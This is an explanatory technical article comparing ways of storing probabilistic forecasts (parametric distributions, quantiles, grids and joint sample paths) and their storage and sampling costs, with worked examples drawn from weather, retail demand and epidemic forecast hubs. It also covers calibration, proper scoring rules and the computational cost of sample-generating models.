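# Probabilistic forecasts as Monte Carlo samples or as parametric distributions: cost, calibration and scoring

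## What forms can a probabilistic forecast take?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each possible value of an unknown quantity, while an ordinary forecast gives one number. Weather services, epidemiologists, central banks and retailers issue probabilistic forecasts and store them as a formula with a few parameters, a list of thresholds, or hundreds of simulated futures. The form limits what a user can compute from the forecast and affects how anyone can check it against what happened.

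Suppose a forecaster expects a temperature of 18 °C in a town at 2 p.m. tomorrow, with errors that follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is 2 °C. The probabilities that this forecast assigns to all possible temperatures make up its *predictive distribution*. One way to write down a predictive distribution is its *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), which gives the probability that the outcome is at or below each value. The CDF at 20 °C is 0.84, so there is a 16% chance of a temperature above 20 °C. The inverse of the CDF gives *quantiles*. The 90% quantile is the temperature with 90% of the predicted probability below it, about 20.6 °C.

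If the forecast covers all 24 hours of the day and three components (temperature, wind speed and humidity), there are H = 24 time steps and D = 3 components, or 72 unknown quantities. The predictive distribution of any one of them alone is a *marginal distribution*. The *joint distribution* covers all 72, including how they vary together. The marginals do not determine the joint distribution. Suppose the temperature at 3 p.m. has the same marginal as the temperature at 2 p.m. With these marginals, the chance that both temperatures exceed 20 °C is about 2.5% if they are independent and 16% if they are always equal. The next section covers the questions for which this difference matters.

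### Four ways to write a distribution down

A *parametric distribution* is a formula and a few numbers, such as a normal distribution for temperature with mean 18 and standard deviation 2. A user can compute the probability of any temperature range from it to as many digits as they like, even far out in the tails. However, the chosen family limits the shape of the forecast; a normal distribution, for example, is always symmetric.

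A quantile list gives the forecast's values at chosen probability levels instead of a formula for the whole distribution. A neural network can learn these values directly, without assuming a distribution family. Darts, an open-source Python library for time-series forecasting, has 17 default levels for its neural networks, from 1% to 99%. The list doesn't specify the distribution between neighbouring quantiles or beyond the outermost ones, so the user has to supply a rule for both.

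A grid lists values of a quantity with the density or the CDF at each value. A histogram is similar but coarser, giving a probability for each bin. Grids suit one quantity at a time, because a grid for the joint distribution of 72 quantities, with 100 points per axis, would need 100^72 points.

A sample set is a list of random draws from the predictive distribution. When the forecast covers many steps and components, each draw is a *sample path*, one simulated future for all of them. The m paths of one forecast form an *ensemble*, and each path is called a member. The user estimates the probability of an event as the share of members in which it happens.

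Epidemic forecasting has had to accommodate all of these forms at once because different research teams submit different ones. *The Zoltar forecast archive* (2020) describes a database for forecasts from many fields. Its data model allows "named" (parametric), sample, bin and quantile forecasts, plus single-value point forecasts. A named distribution can be converted unambiguously into samples, bins or quantiles, and samples can be converted into bins or quantiles. Converting bins or quantiles back to samples is only approximate, and the accuracy depends on how fine the bins or quantiles are. The published version, by Reich, Cornell and colleagues (2021), reports that the archive took in around 100 million rows of COVID-19 forecast data from more than 40 teams.

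The Hubverse is a set of shared standards for collecting epidemic forecasts. According to its page *Model output*, means, medians, quantiles, CDF values and category probabilities all summarize the marginal distribution for one combination of, say, place and week. Samples can also capture dependence across combinations, but only if the file records which draws belong together. Some forecasting hubs therefore treat rows with the same sample index as one draw from a joint distribution, according to the same page. Without such a rule, the rows support only marginal statements.

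### What conversion loses

Squiggle, a programming language for estimates under uncertainty, often has to convert between forms. In its documentation, Gooen (2022, *Three Formats of Distributions*) distinguishes symbolic formats (the formula), graph formats (x and y coordinates along the density) and sample sets. Symbolic formats are compact and exact, but very few calculations can be solved symbolically. The sum of two independent normal distributions is normal, for example, but most other combinations don't produce a named distribution. Graph formats allow more operations but lose some accuracy. Gooen describes sample sets as "slow and lossy, but very general-purpose", with the greatest losses in the tails.

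Turning a formula into a graph is easy. The program picks x values that span most of the distribution, perhaps 99.9% of it, and computes the density at each. Values outside that range then get zero probability, which Gooen acknowledges is wrong. Turning samples into a graph takes more judgement, because the usual method, kernel density estimation, puts a small bump over every sample and adds the bumps up, and someone has to choose how wide the bumps are. Gooen knew of no straightforward way to turn samples back into a formula. The suggested workaround is to fit the metalog, a flexible family of distributions that can approximate almost any reasonable shape.

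Later versions of the language make these conversions automatically. According to Squiggle's *Dist*, a reference page, scoring a forecast requires the graph format, by then renamed "point set", and converting other formats to it involves some loss. Even a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 produces a sample set by default; a user who wants to keep the formula has to ask for the symbolic version. Point sets round some small probabilities down to zero, which can matter a great deal when Squiggle uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows, so rounding can make it infinite even for two ordinary distributions.

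Converting quantiles to samples damages the tails in a similar way. To draw a sample from a list of quantiles, Darts picks a random probability level between 0 and 1 and interpolates linearly between the two nearest quantiles. If the level falls below the lowest quantile or above the highest, Darts returns that outermost quantile. With a list that runs from 1% to 99%, about 2% of all samples therefore land exactly on the two end values and none go past them, so the samples can't be used to estimate the risk of an afternoon more extreme than those values.

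### How much each form has to store

For the weather forecast with 72 unknown quantities, the counts come out as follows.

| Form | Numbers to store | Holds dependence between quantities? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal marginals | 72 × 2 = 144 | No |
| 17 quantiles for each quantity | 72 × 17 = 1,224 | No |
| Full joint normal | 72 means + 2,628 variances and covariances = 2,700 | Yes, of the kind a normal allows |
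| Density grid, 100 points for each quantity | 72 × 100 × 2 = 14,400 | No |
| 1,000 sample paths | 72 × 1,000 = 72,000 | Yes, if the model drew the paths jointly |

The 2,628 numbers are one variance for each of the 72 quantities and one covariance for each pair, or 72 × 73 / 2 in total. At eight bytes a number, the 1,000 paths take up 576 kilobytes, which is little for one forecast, but an archive of 10,000 such forecasts would need 5.8 gigabytes. Storing the normal marginals instead would take 11.5 megabytes.

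Which form needs less storage depends on the number of quantities being forecast, though. Storage for sample paths grows in proportion to that number, while storage for a full joint normal grows with its square. With 1,000 paths, the two need equal storage at 1,997 quantities, and the joint normal needs more beyond that. An hourly forecast of 12 variables for one week has 2,016 quantities, which is just above that number.

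The parametric forecast in the first row of the table is a set of separate marginals, but many parametric forecasts are joint distributions. Some of these need far fewer than 2,700 numbers, because the model calculates the covariances from a formula. In a random walk, for example, each hour's temperature is the previous hour's plus an independent normal step with variance σ². The temperature h hours ahead then has variance hσ², and its covariance with the temperature at any later hour is also hσ². Two numbers, the latest reading and σ, therefore determine the joint distribution of all 24 hourly temperatures.

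State-space models extend this idea by describing a series through a hidden state, such as a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, which changes from step to step. If the equations are linear and the disturbances normal, all future values are jointly normal. A Gaussian process also gives a joint normal distribution, but it uses a chosen function to calculate the covariance of any two values from their times. The forecasting library *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues, 2019) includes both kinds of model alongside neural networks.

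### A parametric model can deliver samples

You can't tell from a forecast's form what kind of model produced it. Darts, for example, stores nearly all forecasts in the same container, which Herzen, Lässig and colleagues (2022) describe in *Darts* as a three-dimensional array with axes for time, component and sample. The weather forecast with 1,000 paths would be a 24 × 3 × 1,000 array. A forecast is deterministic if it has one value along the sample axis and probabilistic if it has more. Herzen and colleagues chose samples because they need no parametric form and can capture any joint distribution. The array was originally built on xarray, a Python package for labelled arrays. According to Darts' *RELEASE NOTES*, version 0.36.0 of June 2025 moved it to NumPy, which made some operations orders of magnitude faster.

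Several of the models that fill this array are parametric. In Darts, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, two classical methods that extrapolate from a series' own past, assume normal distributions. Darts' *Overview of Forecasting Models* includes an example that uses exponential smoothing to forecast 36 months of airline passengers with 500 samples. The result is 18,000 numbers, although 36 means and 36 standard deviations would describe each month's marginal distribution exactly.

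Darts can also return the parameters themselves. With the option `predict_likelihood_parameters`, a model returns, for example, a mean and a standard deviation for each step instead of draws. Darts' *Likelihoods for RegressionModel* lists two conditions: the user must request a single sample, and the forecast must be no longer than the block of steps that the model produces at once. Beyond that block, the model takes its own forecasts as input. Each sample path then leads to different parameters at the next step, so one mean and one standard deviation no longer describe the result.

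Darts' guide describes the samples as coming from "the joint distribution over time and components". The array can hold joint samples, but some models don't produce them. When a neural network in Darts uses a normal distribution, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every step and component, and the source code then draws each value separately. Within one block of output, a member that is unusually warm at 2 p.m. is no more likely than any other member to be warm at 3 p.m. Darts' *Likelihoods for TorchForecastingModel* confirms that univariate families such as the normal treat each component independently. The Dirichlet distribution, which describes shares that add up to one, does model the components jointly. A multivariate normal appears in the source code only as an unfinished draft under the heading "TODO". Values at different steps do become dependent when a model feeds its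 own draws back in to produce later steps. The array has the same shape either way, so users have to look at the model to find out whether the paths are joint.

### Sampling error and misspecification

Any forecast made of samples has *sampling error*, the difference between a quantity calculated from the m draws and its value under the distribution they come from, which shrinks as m grows. If an event has probability p and the draws are independent, the share of samples in which it happens has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For the 16% chance of an afternoon above 20 °C, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.37 with 10,000. Some distributions need many more samples than the normal does. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that, according to Darts, forecasts that use it typically need a large number of samples.

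*Misspecification* is the error made when the chosen parametric family cannot match the true distribution. Drawing more samples from the fitted distribution does not reduce it. Suppose that rainfall on a wet day follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm. A normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, both 2 mm, gives a 16% probability to negative rainfall. It also puts the chance of more than 10 mm at about 3 in 100,000, when the true chance is about 1 in 150.

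Sample sets avoid the limits of a named family only when the process that generates them is free of those limits. If a weather simulator handles clouds badly, its ensemble converges, as m grows, on the simulator's own distribution rather than the atmosphere's. Fitting parameters to a short history adds another error that more samples don't reduce. Forecasters often have to choose between a formula with no sampling error whose shape may be wrong and a modest number of samples from a more flexible model, and either can be closer to the truth, depending on the case.

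### Judging a forecast against outcomes

*Calibration* is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 200 days, rain should fall on about 60 of them. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, because a single 30% forecast is compatible with both rain and no rain.

*Sharpness* is how concentrated a predictive distribution is. It depends only on the forecast, not on the outcome. A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of July temperatures every day in July may be well calibrated but of little use to someone planning for tomorrow. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharper one is more informative, but a sharp forecast that is often wrong is worse than a vague one.

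A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the distribution they believe. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability of rain and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for none. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30, so the forecaster can improve their expected score by exaggerating.

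## Which questions need joint sample paths?

Accurate marginals for the temperature at 2 p.m. and at 3 p.m. don't determine the chance that both temperatures exceed 20 °C. Nor do marginals answer many other questions about several time steps, such as how much rain will fall this week, how high a river will rise, when it will first pass the flood mark, and how long it will stay above it.

### Two days with the same marginals

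Suppose a shop expects demand on each of two days to be normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The 95% quantile for either day is then 116.4. All three joint distributions in this table have those marginals.

| Question | Days independent | Correlation 0.8 | Days always equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile of the two-day total | 223.3 | 231.2 | 232.9 |
| Chance that at least one day exceeds 116.4 | 9.75% | 7.5% | 5% |
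| Chance that demand first exceeds 116.4 on day 2 | 4.75% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Chance that both days exceed 116.4 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |

The first row follows from the variance of a sum, which is 10² + 10² + 2ρ × 10 × 10 for correlation ρ. The total's standard deviation is 14.1 when ρ = 0 and 19.0 when ρ = 0.8. A shopkeeper who adds the two daily 95% quantiles gets 232.9, which is right if the days always match but too high in the other two cases. The error grows with the horizon. For 30 independent days, the 95% quantile of the total is 3,090, while the daily quantiles add up to 3,493.

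Adding daily loss quantiles can understate the quantile of the total loss. Suppose a firm has a 4% chance each day of losing 100, independently of other days, and otherwise loses nothing. The 95% quantile of each day's loss is zero, so the quantiles for two days add up to zero. But the chance of at least one loss over the two days is 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of the total loss is 100.

Dependence also raises the values in some rows of the table and lowers them in others. Positive correlation makes a very high total more likely, because busy days tend to come together, but it makes a crossing on at least one day less likely, because the crossings are concentrated in fewer sample paths. A forecaster who assumes independence when demand is persistent will therefore underestimate the risk of a long run above the limit and overestimate the risk of ever crossing it.

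### What a joint formula can answer

If the forecast is a joint normal distribution, finding the distribution of the total doesn't require samples. The total is also normal, with a mean equal to the sum of the daily means and a variance equal to the sum of every entry in the covariance matrix. The same reasoning works for any weighted sum, such as a weekly average or the difference between Monday and Friday. Most other families of distributions have no such simple rule, even when the days are independent.

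The maximum is harder, even for a normal distribution. The maximum over H steps stays at or below a limit only if all H values do, so the probability of this is the joint CDF with all H arguments set to the limit. This has no general closed form for the normal. A computer can integrate numerically over two daily values, which gives the 7.5% in the table, but a grid over 24 hourly values would be far too large, and the standard routines for that many dimensions use random or quasi-random points. Crossing times require the same calculation, because the probability of no crossing in the first k steps is the probability that all k values stay below the limit.

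Drawing paths from the joint normal and counting those where the event occurs is simpler. With 10,000 simulated pairs of days, the estimate of the 7.5% chance would have a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. Some special cases have shortcuts, but paths let the user ask about the maximum, the crossing time and the run length without a new derivation for each.

### Sklar's theorem

Sklar's theorem, named after the mathematician Abe Sklar, separates a joint distribution into its marginals and its dependence. For any joint CDF F with marginal CDFs F₁, …, F_H, there is a function C such that

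F(y₁, …, y_H) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_H(y_H)).

The function C is a *copula*, the joint CDF of H quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1. If the marginals are continuous, only one copula fits a given joint distribution. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. A list of marginals is therefore compatible with infinitely many joint distributions, one for each copula.

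Let u and v be the probabilities that demand stays at or below 116.4 on day 1 and day 2, both 0.95. The chance that neither day exceeds the limit is C(u, v), where C is the copula. If the days are independent, C(u, v) = uv, which gives 0.9025. If they always rise and fall together, C(u, v) = min(u, v), or 0.95. If they always move in opposite directions, C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0), or 0.90. Every other copula gives a value between the last two, which are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The marginals therefore show only that the chance of at least one crossing is between 5% and 10%.

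*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) uses these extreme copulas to prove the general result. For any continuous marginals over two or more steps, at least two joint distributions share those marginals but give different probabilities to events that depend on the path. More training data or a better fit at each step doesn't help, because the marginals don't specify how the steps depend on each other.

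### Six forecasting tasks

Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on large collections of series so that they can forecast new ones with little or no further training. Perez-Diaz and colleagues list six tasks that these models' forecasts serve and ask which form of forecast is enough for each. They use "parametric" to mean a forecast with separate parameters for each step and no joint distribution. The table summarizes what the simpler forms can do.

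| Task | Point forecast | Quantiles or parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| A range for each step | Only with widths taken from past errors | Enough |
| A band that contains the whole path | Only with widths taken from past errors | Needs a dependence assumption or a deliberately wide band |
| Probability of an event over the horizon, such as a five-day loss above 5% | Unsuitable | Needs a dependence assumption |
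| First crossing or length of a run | One date, with no uncertainty | Needs a dependence assumption |
| Total over a window | Expected total only | Enough for the expected total; the rest needs a dependence assumption |
| Realistic scenarios for stress tests | One baseline | Needs a dependence assumption |

Sample paths support all six tasks directly, and the method is nearly the same for each. The user computes the quantity of interest on every path and looks at how it varies across paths. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, a blog post, applies this to a product with 900 units in stock and a two-month delivery time. The planner adds up demand month by month along every path and finds the first month by which more than 10% of the paths have used up the stock. The order must go out two months earlier. Monthly quantiles can't give this date, because it depends on whether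 high-demand months follow one another.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues call sample paths "strictly most expressive" because paths can be reduced to quantiles, parameters or a single number, while rebuilding paths from any of these requires a copula from another source. The reduction is exact only in the limit of many paths. A hundred paths give a poor estimate of a 1-in-1,000 loss, and a formula for the joint distribution may give a far better one. The paths must also come from a model that links the time steps, or they will have the wrong run lengths when the series is persistent.

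Many foundation models don't produce sample paths. Perez-Diaz and colleagues classified 53 models published between 2017 and October 2025 by the richest output each paper proposed. Only 11 give sample paths, while 28 give point forecasts, 7 give parameters for each step and 7 give quantiles.

The classification somewhat undercounts the models that can produce sample paths. DeepAR, a neural network developed at Amazon, is in the parametric group, but *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* quotes a passage from the DeepAR paper that describes summing sample paths over a span of time to get quantiles of total demand. TACTiS-2, in the same group, is built around a copula. Most of the models would still lack sample paths if these two were reclassified.

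Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave out sample paths. Amazon's Chronos generated them, but its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 produce quantiles instead. According to Perez-Diaz and colleagues, the developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts from the change. Users who need only a range for each day benefit, but those who need a weekly total must now model for themselves how the days depend on one another.

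### Epidemic peaks

Hospitals preparing for an epidemic need to know how high admissions will peak, and many forecasts in 2020 presented this badly. Modellers typically simulated hundreds of epidemic curves, sorted the values separately for each day and published the percentiles as a shaded band. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) illustrated the problem in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, using an invented island called Transmithaca. Its million inhabitants know everything about an approaching virus except when it will arrive. The simulated epidemics all have the same shape and peak at more than 4,000 cases, but they start on different dates. On any day only some of the curves are near their peaks, so the daily percentiles suggest a peak of 2,000 to 3,000.

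Juul and colleagues then examined 500 simulated curves of daily hospital admissions in Denmark, covering 5 May to 1 October 2020. Danish forecasters had produced them under the worst-case assumption that people would stop social distancing. Of these curves, 67% peaked above the 75th percentile for the day of their peak. In two other ensembles, which assumed moderate and best-case distancing, the figures were 54% and 38%.

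Some excess over 25% is to be expected, because a curve on its own peak day is likely to be high compared with the others. Each daily percentile correctly describes its own day, but it is a mistake to read the top of the band as a range for the peak. Juul and colleagues compared different summaries of the same simulations and did not check them against later admissions, so their results don't show whether the Danish forecasts were accurate.

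They proposed summarizing whole curves instead. One option is to rank the curves by how central they are and shade the region that the most central half covers. Another is to count the curves in which a given scenario occurs. Their heat map shows, for every x and y, the share of curves with at least x consecutive days of at least y admissions. For the worst-case ensemble, the risk of 400 or more admissions a day for 40 days in a row was below 1%, a figure that can't be calculated from daily percentiles.

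Forecasters can also publish both kinds of summary. *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models* (2021) uses 100 simulated paths of demand for intensive-care beds to calculate a median and intervals for each day. It then finds the date and size of the peak on each path and reports separate intervals for those.

### What one hub gained by collecting paths

The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which combined long-range projections from several research teams, switched from quantiles to sample paths in mid-2022. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compares the two forms using the first round after the switch. Teams projected weekly cases and deaths for up to a year under four scenarios, which differed in who would get a second booster and how well vaccines would work. The analysis covered cases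 and deaths in Belgium and the Netherlands, and cases in Spain. Five teams contributed 5,920 paths, up to 100 per model for each target and scenario. The researchers reduced these paths to 23 quantiles per week, so both forms came from the same simulations.

Sherratt and colleagues could calculate cumulative totals and the number, size and timing of peaks from the paths, but could not meaningfully estimate them from the weekly quantiles. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control had asked about all of these quantities. The cumulative total exceeded the previous year's in 10% of the paths, but that figure pools different countries, outcomes and scenarios, so it isn't the probability of any one event.

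For cases in Spain, the upper end of Sherratt and colleagues' 98% interval averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when they pooled all the paths, and 173 when they took the median of the models' quantiles. Most of this sixfold difference comes from how the models were combined rather than from the use of paths, because a median across models discards a single model's extreme projections, while pooling keeps them. When they pooled distributions reconstructed from the quantiles, the result was nearly identical to pooling the paths. Quantiles are therefore good enough for a weekly interval across several models, provided that the hub pools them.

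The researchers also used the paths to update the projections without asking the teams for new ones. As new data came in, they gave more weight to paths that had been close to the observed cases or deaths, whichever model or scenario the paths came from. The benefit was modest. The weighted ensembles' weighted interval score, a measure of error for forecasts stored as quantiles, was typically 0.99 times that of the unweighted ensemble, where lower is better. The ratio fell to 0.77 with weights based on all 31 weeks of data, but those data included the outcomes being predicted.

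Sherratt and colleagues did not test how many paths a team should submit. They note that quantiles might describe the distribution more stably when there are only a few paths per model. Collecting only paths would also exclude models that produce quantiles directly and have no joint distribution to sample from.

### What forecast hubs accept

Hubs built on the Hubverse standards can now request either form. *modelimportance (2026)*, which describes a software package for evaluating the models in an ensemble, reports 31 such hubs in March 2026, including some for development and training. Hubverse's *Sample output type* explains that a hub specifies which rows must share a sample index by listing the columns that must stay constant within one sample.

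If a hub that forecasts the shares of several virus variants lists the date, the location and the number of weeks ahead, the shares of all variants in a given week must have the same index. A team may also use one index across several weeks, though the hub doesn't require it. A team that links the weeks but samples each variant separately fails validation.

This check covers only the labels, so a team could pass by drawing every week independently and giving the draws a shared index. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), tried to prevent this in its 2025–26 season. According to the CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, quantiles of weekly hospital admissions remained the main format, but teams could add exactly 100 samples for each place and week, connected across a four-week span. The CDC asked teams to describe how they had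 built the paths and not to submit samples drawn solely from their quantile forecasts.

For the US COVID-19 scenario hub's 2024 round on health disparities, the *Data submission instructions* require 100 to 300 sample paths per group and make the 23 quantiles optional. Each path must link the weeks and the racial and ethnic groups so that users can add up infections or deaths across weeks or groups. The samples take up four to thirteen times as many rows as the quantiles would.

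Hubs that mainly collect quantiles can still collect forecasts for specific properties of the whole path. FluSight, for example, had separate targets for the week of the season's peak, forecast as probabilities, and the size of the peak, forecast as quantiles. This works if the organizers know the question before the season starts. A user who later wants the total for January and February can't derive its distribution from the quantiles collected. Separately produced forecasts may also be inconsistent, for example if the predicted peak is lower than a weekly forecast implies.

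### Questions that marginals can answer

Marginals are enough when a decision concerns one time step. A factory that sets a temperature alarm for each minute needs only that minute's distribution, and a grid operator judging whether wind power will cover the next hour's load needs only that hour's. Nixtla, which makes forecasting software, recommends separate intervals for monitoring, alerts and dashboards, and simulated paths for questions about how a series might develop.

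The expected value of a sum doesn't depend on the joint distribution either. In the shop example, the expected total is 200 in every column of the table. The expected number of days above 116.4 is also 0.1 in every column, although the chance of at least one such day varies from 5% to 9.75%. Expected total cost works the same way if each day's cost depends only on that day's demand. A bakery that throws away its leftovers each evening can therefore plan each morning's baking from that day's marginal. If it sells leftovers the next day, it needs paths, because today's demand affects tomorrow's stock.

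The bounds are sometimes tight enough to make a decision without joint sample paths. If a dam has a 0.1% chance of overflowing on each of seven days, the chance of at least one overflow during the week is between 0.1% and 0.7%, however the days depend on each other. An operator who would act on a 0.1% risk, or who would accept a 0.7% risk, does not need to know that dependence.

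## How are sample paths generated, and what do they cost?

A forecaster who needs weekly totals, peaks or crossing times has to draw paths in which the values depend on one another. The methods differ mainly in how many times they run the forecasting model and how many of those runs can happen in parallel.

### Simulating a fitted statistical model

For a random walk in hourly temperature, a program starts from the latest reading, draws a normal step with standard deviation σ, adds it to the temperature, and repeats until it has 24 values. One hundred such paths take 2,400 draws and 2,400 additions, which a laptop finishes in less than a millisecond. If past steps don't look normal, the forecaster can draw from the model's recorded errors instead. This method, called bootstrapping, doesn't require choosing a distribution family, but it never produces a step larger than the largest on record.

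A program can also draw all the values of a joint normal forecast together. It first factors the covariance matrix, which takes roughly n³/3 operations for n quantities and is needed only once for any number of paths. It then multiplies the factor by n independent normal draws to get each path. The factoring takes about 124,000 operations for the 72 weather quantities and 2.7 billion for a week of 12 hourly variables.

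### Drawing one step at a time

DeepAR takes the series so far and outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next step only. In *autoregressive sampling*, the program draws a value from that distribution, feeds it back to the network as if it were an observation, and runs the network again for the following step. Each step therefore depends on the earlier draws. If the value drawn for 2 p.m. is warm, the network will usually forecast a warmer 3 p.m. on that path.

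A path of H steps needs H network evaluations, so m paths need m × H, or 2,400 for 100 paths of 24 hourly steps. The steps within a path must run in order because each step uses the value drawn at the previous one. Paths are independent of each other, so they can run in parallel. Darts does this by stacking copies of the input. With a batch size of 32 and a single series, it runs 32 paths at once, so 500 paths take 16 batches.

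Parallel hardware generates sample paths faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations. *From Samples to Scenarios* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts the operations that several models need to forecast eight exchange rates. DeepAR needed 29,000 for one path and 2.9 million for 100.

The first version of Chronos also draws one step at a time. It rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels, called tokens, and uses a language model to predict the next token. *Byte Pair Encoding for Efficient Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tests tokens that stand for recurring patterns several steps long, so a forecast needs fewer tokens. On one dataset, the forecast time for the smallest model size fell from 0.031 seconds to between 0.016 and 0.022, depending on how strongly the tokens compressed the series. Medium compression also reduced the squared error slightly.

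Other networks save time by producing a block of several steps at each evaluation. With eight-hour blocks, a 24-hour path needs three evaluations instead of 24.

### How early errors build up

An unusual early draw affects every later step on the same path. This is a legitimate part of the forecast's uncertainty, but model errors spread in the same way. DeepAR takes observed histories as input during training but its own draws when forecasting, so an error at one step distorts the input to the next.

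Suppose the temperature's departure from its usual daily pattern shrinks by 5% each hour, apart from random disturbances with standard deviation σ, but the fitted model uses 10%. If φ is the fraction of the departure that remains after one hour, the variance h hours ahead is σ²(1 − φ^(2h))/(1 − φ²). At 24 hours, the true standard deviation is 3.06σ and the model's is 2.29σ, so the forecast is 25% too narrow. The same mistake raises the typical error of a one-hour forecast by only about 1%, so a check on one-hour forecasts could easily miss it.

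An early error can shrink, persist or grow, depending on the system. In this example, an error of 1 °C in the first hour shrinks to about 0.3 °C by hour 24. In a random walk it stays at 1 °C, and in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere it tends to grow.

### Drawing a whole path at once

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it gradually, with a network evaluation at each denoising step. TimeGrad, an early diffusion model for forecasting, repeats this process for every time step and feeds each result back in. Sampling therefore takes m × H × S evaluations, where S is the number of denoising steps. Dai and colleagues counted 190 million operations per path for TimeGrad, about 6,500 times as many as for DeepAR.

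Flow matching can avoid the factor H by generating all the time steps together. Let Y be an observed future with H × D values, and let Z be an array of independent normal noise of the same shape. In training, the program mixes them as

X_t = (1 − t)Z + tY

for a random t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction Y − Z from X_t, t and the history. To make a forecast, the program draws new noise and follows the predicted direction from t = 0 to t = 1 in S small steps. The result is one path. Its values can depend on each other because the network moves them all together.

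An ordinary flow model can't take this route in a single step. At t = 0 the noise contains no information about the future, so the network's best prediction of Y − Z is the average future minus Z. A full-length step would therefore end at the average future for any Z, and all m paths would be identical. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flow model TSFlow uses 32 evaluations per path and Sundial, another flow model, uses 50.

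PathFM, the model that Yao and colleagues developed, needs only one or two network evaluations for each block of output. They first trained an ordinary flow model, the teacher, and then used it to train a second network, the student, to predict 20 successive directions from one evaluation. One evaluation of the student was about as accurate as ten of the teacher. All the paths of a forecast can also share a single copy of the history. In a test with 16 series and 480 future steps, sharing the history cut the teacher's time from 2,664 to 827 milliseconds, and also switching to a two-evaluation student cut it to 202.

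### Weather ensembles

Weather services run a physical simulator from several slightly different estimates of the current atmosphere, all compatible with the observations. Many also add random disturbances to the simulated physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs 50 of these disturbed simulations, called members, and one undisturbed member, so an ensemble requires 51 full simulations. The thousands of time steps in each simulation must run in order, but the members can run in parallel.

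Google DeepMind's GenCast replaces the simulator with a diffusion model that samples the weather 12 hours ahead, then uses that sample as input for the next step. A 15-day ensemble member takes 30 steps, each with dozens of network evaluations. DeepMind reported that generating one member takes about eight minutes on one TPU chip, and separate chips can generate members in parallel.

This table gives the counts for 100 paths of 24 steps.

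| Generator | Network evaluations | Rounds that must run in order |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, one step at a time | 100 × 24 = 2,400 | 24 |
| Autoregressive, eight-step blocks | 100 × 3 = 300 | 3 |
| Diffusion at every time step, 100 denoising steps | 100 × 24 × 100 = 240,000 | 2,400 |
| Flow over the whole path, 50 evaluations | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 50 |
| Flow reduced to one evaluation | 100 | 1 |
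| Quantiles or parameters for every step, no paths | 1 | 1 |

The evaluations aren't equally expensive. A flow network processes all 24 hours each time, while DeepAR processes one.

### How many paths are enough?

Suppose a user computes a quantity from each path, such as a weekly total, and its standard deviation across paths is s. If the paths are independent, the average of that quantity over m paths has a standard error of s/√m. With s = 2 °C, 100 paths give a standard error of 0.2 °C and 400 give 0.1 °C. Halving the error takes four times as many paths, and one more decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many. The formula contains neither H nor D, so estimating the average of a total of 2,016 quantities takes no more paths than estimating the average of a single temperature with the same s.

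The estimate of an event's probability p is also an average, counting 1 for each path where the event happens and 0 for each of the others, so its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/m), follows the same rule. For rare events, the standard error relative to p, √((1 − p)/(mp)), is more informative. Estimating a 1% risk to within a relative standard error of 10% takes 9,900 paths, and a 0.1% risk takes 99,900. With only 32 paths, a 1% event has a 72% chance of not appearing.

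Drawing more paths doesn't correct errors in the model. Yao and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a sample average is (model mean − true mean)² + s²/m, where m is the number of paths and s is the standard deviation of the model's forecast. If the model's mean is off by 0.5 °C and s = 2 °C, the typical error is 0.54 °C with 100 paths and 0.50 °C with 10,000.

A closed-form answer takes far less computation where one exists. If the forecast for 2 p.m. is normal, a single evaluation of the normal CDF, perhaps a few dozen arithmetic operations, gives the 16% chance of more than 20 °C. Sampling needs about 15,000 draws to estimate that chance with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If an autoregressive network takes 24 steps to reach that hour, it must be evaluated more than 350,000 times. However, such a network has a formula only for the distribution of its next step,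 so later hours usually have no closed form.

The 1/√m rule assumes independent draws, but evenly spread draws can be more accurate. For each value in the starting noise, PathFM divides the normal distribution into m equally likely bins, takes the midpoint of each, and shuffles the midpoints among the paths. On fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, 32 paths generated this way were almost as accurate at individual time steps as 256 independent ones. The gain was smaller when Yao and colleagues scored whole paths, with 32 evenly spread paths doing better than 32 independent ones but worse than 128.

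### Chronos switches to quantiles, and PathFM returns to paths

*Chronos* (2024), which introduced the model of the same name, lists the speed of the larger versions as a possible limitation and notes that even a point forecast required several samples. A 64-step forecast with 20 paths takes 1,280 token predictions, although the paths can run in parallel on the same hardware.

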